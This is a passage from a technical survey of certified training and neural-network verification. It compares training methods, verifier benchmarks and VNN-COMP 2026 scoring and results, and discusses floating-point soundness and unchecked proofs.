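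CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) uses CROWN only for the final bound. Training starts with this tighter bound and moves towards the pure interval bound as the radius grows, at a rate set by a second weight, β.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

On a fixed network, a tighter relaxation certifies more images, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) confirms this on an MNIST network with ordinary training. But when the same architecture was trained separately with each relaxation, interval training often gave higher certified robustness than training with CROWN or DeepZ, even though both are tighter.

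*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) explains why gradient descent struggles to find good weights when training uses tighter relaxations, and credits the explanation to Jovanović and colleagues and to Lee and colleagues. Tighter relaxations produce losses with jumps and kinks. These losses also react strongly to small changes in the weights, which suggests many local minima.

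CROWN's adaptive rule can make its bounds jump, and is one source of such jumps, because it switches the lower slope from 0 to 1 when u reaches |l|. If a neuron's input range is [−1, 0.99], the lower bound on its output is 0. If a small change in the weights moves the range to [−1, 1.01], the bound drops to −1. The gradient on either side of the switch does not reflect this drop. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

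Jumps can't be the whole explanation, because DeepZ uses Fast-Lin's relaxation, whose slope u/(u − l) changes continuously as a neuron becomes stable. For DeepZ, sensitivity is the more plausible cause. Each slope is a ratio of bounds that depend on the slopes of earlier layers, so the loss can bend sharply within a single training step. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes averaging the loss over Gaussian noise, which turns a jump into a gradual change.

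Part of the paradox may come from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 automated trials for each method and benchmark on a seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% verified accuracy and 76.33% clean accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP had higher verified accuracy (35.35% to 34.41%) but lower clean accuracy. The tighter CROWN-IBP loss helped when the perturbations were small, but it is only partly tight, so these results don't show how a loss based on full CROWN bounds would perform.

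### Mixing attacks into the loss

Newer methods use the interval bound sparingly. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, minimises

> α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at a PGD example).

The worst-case loss in the ball is at least the loss at a PGD example and at most the interval loss. A mixture of the two can be above or below the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness. A verifier run after training provides the proof, which is as sound as any other. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, makes a similar compromise by computing interval bounds over a small box around the PGD example instead of the whole ball.

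The interval weight α can be very small. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet with a related loss. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout this range, but verified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

A network trained this way needs a stronger verifier than the bound in its loss. Kaulen and colleagues retrained two published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone. They certified 53.21% of images for the IBP network and 50.09% for the MTL-IBP network, although the MTL-IBP network withstood attacks on 68.76% of images and the IBP network on only 57.50%. The original publication of the MTL-IBP configuration reported 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255 it reported 34.64% with fast bounds and 35.44%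 with branch and bound, a gain of less than one percentage point.

Researchers disagree about how much computing time to spend on such proofs. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for certifiably robust networks and include a competition benchmark of networks trained with MTL-IBP to encourage faster verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues would rather use certified training to produce networks that can be verified quickly. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, without changing which configurations performed best.

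Two recent methods also learn from an adversarially trained "teacher" network of the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a penalty when the activations before the last layer differ from the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the loss at the PGD example with a term that pulls the network's class probabilities there towards the teacher's probabilities on the clean image.

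### Accuracies in 2026

The table gives the highest verified accuracies, in percent, in these 2026 papers for ℓ∞ balls. All the networks except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks certified with α,β-CROWN. The last column shows the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained teachers that Melis and colleagues used.

| Data and radius | Training method | Reported by | Verified | Clean | Teacher, clean |
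|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 98.53 | 99.25 | 99.47 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 94.00 | 98.52 | 99.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 65.08 | 79.21 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 35.84 | 53.69 | 73.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 40.39 | 54.84 | 73.55 |
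| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 30.67 | 39.75 | 46.78 |

SortNet, an older design by Zhang and colleagues, ensures that no score can change by more than the input does, so a margin above 2ε certifies a prediction without any relaxation. It leads by 4.5 points at 8/255 but is far behind on Tiny ImageNet, with 18.18%.

Some of these leads are too small to matter. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT reached 93.98%, two images in 10,000 behind plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed can shift a result by about half a point. AD-CERT's lead over their retuned IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is also about half a point. The choice between methods can also depend on how much clean accuracy matters. At 2/255, De Palma's distilled networks averaged 64.43% verified accuracy over six runs, with 81.59% clean accuracy.

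In a controlled comparison at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report a lead of 5.4 points over De Palma's method. But their rerun of his method certified only 59.80%, far below his own average, so most of the lead may come from that low result. They suggest that the main remaining difference is the teacher.

All these figures are probably optimistic because researchers commonly tune certified training on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they tuned on held-out training images, results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

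The networks that Xu and colleagues trained in 2020 reached 33.4% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 15.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet figure has since nearly doubled, while ReLU networks have gained only about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Better verifiers could raise verified accuracy only slightly on the networks that AD-CERT trains. On every benchmark in the table, these networks' verified accuracy is already within 3.3 points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. To reach much higher verified accuracy, a verifier would have to certify networks that keep more of their accuracy, such as the teachers.

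De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier called OVAL on the first 500 test images of each dataset, with up to 600 seconds per image. His CIFAR-10 teacher for perturbations of 2/255 classified 88.23% of clean test images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 73.26%, but OVAL certified only 1.2%. The student had 81.55% clean accuracy and 64.4% verified accuracy. At 8/255, verified accuracy was 0.0% for the teacher and 35.8% for the student. The teacher did better on Tiny ImageNet, with 17.4% against the student's 32.6%.

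Melis and colleagues report verified accuracy of about zero for their own teacher networks on every dataset, but they tested only ten images per network. Semidefinite bounds may do better on such networks. Dathathri and colleagues used them to certify 39.6% of images at 2/255 on a smaller CIFAR-10 network without certified training, taking up to three hours per instance.

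## What common benchmarks and the annual competition show

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method, and each paper uses its own networks, radii and time limits. These choices can determine which method performs best. A survey benchmark and an annual competition instead run many verifiers on the same problems under the same limits.

### One minute per image

Li and colleagues ran 17 verifiers on seven CIFAR-10 architectures, three fully connected and four convolutional, with 50 to about 200,000 neurons. They trained each architecture twice, once on PGD examples and once with CROWN-IBP, and tested 100 images per network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They limited each verifier to 60 seconds per image so that it could finish all 14 networks in about a day. The comparison omits the newer α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

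The table gives the percentage of images certified on nine of the 14 networks. The letters run from the smallest to the largest architecture of each type. AI² is an early verifier based on abstract interpretation, which the survey counts as branch and bound.

| Network and training | PGD limit | Mixed-integer solver | AI² | Intervals | Fast-Lin | Wong-Kolter | CROWN | SDP (two programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
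| Fully connected A, PGD | 22 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Fully connected B, PGD | 23 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Convolutional A, PGD | 34 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Fully connected A, CROWN-IBP | 28 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 0 |
| Fully connected C, CROWN-IBP | 34 | 0 | 22 | 30 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Convolutional A, CROWN-IBP | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 26 | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| Convolutional B, CROWN-IBP | 39 | 36 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
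| Convolutional C, CROWN-IBP | 40 | 0 | 14 | 38 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional D, CROWN-IBP | 31 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Exact methods did best on the smallest network. Every method did badly on the other PGD-trained networks, and on the four that the table omits, no verifier certified more than 1% of the images. The usual order of tightness reversed on the CROWN-IBP networks. On convolutional network C, interval arithmetic certified 38 of the 40 images that withstood the PGD attack, because CROWN-IBP training ends on interval bounds.

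A zero in this table can mean that the bound was too loose or that the program ran out of time. Fast-Lin and Wong-Kolter perform the same computation, and their results agree on 13 of the 14 networks. On the other, which is the largest, the Wong-Kolter code certified 5% and the Fast-Lin code certified nothing, so the difference must come from the programs. CROWN's zero on convolutional network C probably also comes from its program, since DeepPoly, which uses the same relaxation, certified 7%.

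Both SDP programs scored zero on all 14 networks, even the one with 50 neurons. One of them, SDPVerify, solves the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the matrix P for the smallest network already has 3,123 rows. The largest problem that Raghunathan and colleagues solved had 1,135 rows and took 25 minutes. If the time grows with the cube of the number of rows, the 50-neuron network needs almost nine hours per image. The zeros therefore reflect speed and don't measure tightness. Li and colleagues rank SDP bounds as tighter than LP bounds, but they advise users to choose complete or linear methods because even the specialised first-order solver needs hours for a network with about a thousand neurons.

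### How the 2026 competition scores a verifier

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 edition. A benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Most instances involve checking whether any input in a given box violates the property.

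The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines. Each team picks one of three machine types of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the larger GPU, and the other three used the one without a GPU.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

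α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The penalty for wrong answers decided third place. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but gave 86 wrong answers, which cost it more than the correct ones earned and left it with a score of zero. Had its wrong answers across the track counted as timeouts, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

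Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines bound propagation, optimised ReLU slopes, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a GPU.

The margin between the first two tools is small, and more than half of it comes from one benchmark of 45 instances. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, but neither proved any of the instances.

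### Results by type of network

The table shows how many instances each of five tools solved in nine of the benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that relies on CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, placed ninth.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
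| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 35 |
| Convolutional networks with certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Vision Transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | 0 |
| Shifted digits, ReLU and sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| Power grid, ReLU, sigmoid and sine | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
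| Traffic signs, binary activations | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row covers the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Some of the property checks on these networks originally took days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now complete all 186 checks within a limit of just under two minutes per check.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 for input changes that ranged from a single pixel to every input value. It left 77 of 200 instances undecided at a radius of 1/255 on vision Transformers with less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters. Those Transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make them easier to verify.

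Sigmoid functions are no longer much harder to verify at this scale, since six tools solved every instance with shifted digits. The tools still cannot handle binary activations. None proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, where an activation outputs −1 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. Relaxation helps little with such a jump. When a ReLU's input ranges from −δ to δ, the triangle relaxation lets the output at zero exceed the true value by at most δ/2, which shrinks with the perturbation. For the binary activation, the smallest convex region allows every output from −1 to 1 at zero, however small δ is.

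The choice between PyRAT and NeuralSAT depends on the network. NeuralSAT solved more instances on the residual networks and the power-grid models, while PyRAT solved more on the Transformers and on a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming (163 of 194, compared with 121 for NeuralSAT).

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 instances of the main track. Besides the 77 Transformer instances, they include 63 on the residual networks, 22 on the networks with certified training, and 28 on fully connected classifiers with a limit of about 30 seconds each. The benchmark with certified training was hard by design. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on 60,000 properties of six networks, and 2,994 of them timed out. He then drew 18 of the 60 competition instances from those timeouts.

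Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough measure of what branch and bound and cutting planes add to the linear bounds. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. Some of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. The proposers of the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Transformer benchmarks had also removed the instances that CROWN could prove alone, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on those three.

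### No entrant used a semidefinite program

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions semidefinite programming. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools are again GPU programs that combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The top six tools relied on linear bounds, zonotopes or star sets (a related way to represent sets of neuron values), some of them together with LP or mixed-integer solvers, and none used an SDP.

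The time limits are a likely reason that the competition's leading tools don't use semidefinite methods. In 2026, tools typically had 100 seconds per image instance, far less than the first-order SDP solver needs. SDP-CROWN would fit within such a limit, but its published gains are for ℓ2 balls and the image benchmarks use boxes. The competition has therefore not measured how well semidefinite methods would do.

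### Real arithmetic and floating-point networks

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, while a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. For example, the common 32-bit format stores every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218.

Take a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1, and two hidden layers of one neuron each:

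> z₁ = ReLU(x + 16,777,216),
>
> z₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 16,777,216),
>
> margin = z₂ − 0.25.

In real arithmetic, z₂ = x, so the margin is at least 0.25 and the prediction is safe. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the range, so z₂ is 0, the margin is −0.25, and the network misclassifies every input the proof covers.

Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can also produce a wrong bound. Both neurons are always on, so CROWN only adds up the biases, starting from the output. In 32-bit arithmetic, −0.25 − 16,777,216 rounds to −16,777,216, and adding the first layer's 16,777,216 gives 0. The computed bound on the margin is therefore 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, twice the true minimum in real arithmetic.

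A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With only this change, it would still certify this network if its bounds were precise enough, because the margin is positive in real arithmetic. To cover the network as run, the bounds must also include the rounding error of each operation in the network, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

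Training does not normally produce weights like these, but a dishonest developer could deliberately build in such a weakness. A single 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about one part in 17 million, so on an ordinary classifier rounding matters mainly when the margin is close to zero. Li and colleagues cite Zombori and colleagues and Jia and Rinard, who found complete verifiers that were unsound in floating point and showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw to fool them.

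Few developers in the competition claim more than real-arithmetic soundness for their tools. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs without GPU acceleration. They entered it on a machine without a GPU in 2025 but on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not apply to its latest scores.

### The 2026 rule on counterexamples

Rounding also complicates the judging. If the smallest margin in a box is 0.00003, one tool may prove that the property holds while another returns the input with that margin as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted small violations of the constraints, so both answers could count as correct. Accepting violations of the input constraints also enlarges the box, and a property that holds on the original box may fail on the larger one.

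In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. The input has to lie in the original box, with no tolerance. If the computed outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points. If the outputs violate it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but other tools lose none.

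In the example with a margin of 0.00003, both tools still earn 10 points for contradictory answers. The rule prevents a penalty for the tool with the proof but does not determine which tool is right.

The reference run is also a floating-point computation. On the two-neuron network above, a 32-bit run would report a margin of −0.25 and confirm the counterexample, so a tool with a correct proof in real arithmetic would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output may differ from the result in real arithmetic, which many verifiers assume, and that borderline cases can change with the details of the run. Using the same software for every reference run makes the verdict reproducible but not necessarily correct.

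### Proofs that nobody checks

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it scores the same as a correct one.

SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On two benchmarks it tied for first place with tools that prove their answers.

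On the Transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT received credit for proofs on all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images for which a strong PGD attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the remaining instances may not expose unsound verifiers. On the benchmark of shifted digits, ACT gave wrong answers on seven of the eight instances that have a counterexample. On the CIFAR-100 networks, it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Its Transformer results may still be correct, but they need an independent check before anyone treats them as the state of the art.

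Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks using a construction based on the one in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. The correct answers are known, and four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where PGD has trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these in 60 instances, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. α,β-CROWN also received its only main-track penalty on this benchmark. The published penalty totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not by themselves measure how often a tool's proofs are wrong.

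The organisers' long-term plan is to require a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

### Tuning and the choice of problems

Complex verifiers have many settings, which the teams choose themselves. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, while other teams adapt their strategy to each benchmark. The scores therefore show what experts can get from their own tools, and a newcomer running the same software on a new network may do worse. Many benchmarks also return from earlier years, so returning teams have time to adapt to them. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future editions.

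Participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the main track, but there is no sign in the scores that this favoured its tool. α,β-CROWN scored the full 100 on all 17 benchmarks that others proposed and fell short only on three of its own. Vibecheck scored slightly higher across the team's seven.

The choice of instances matters more for this comparison. Benchmark proposers remove images that are too easy to prove or to attack, so the share of instances solved is not the network's verified accuracy. Of the instances α,β-CROWN solved, 37% were solved by finding a counterexample, which tests its attack and not its certificates.

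The competition ranks whole programs, so α,β-CROWN's first place does not show how much its relaxation contributed. A slower program with a tighter relaxation could finish last.
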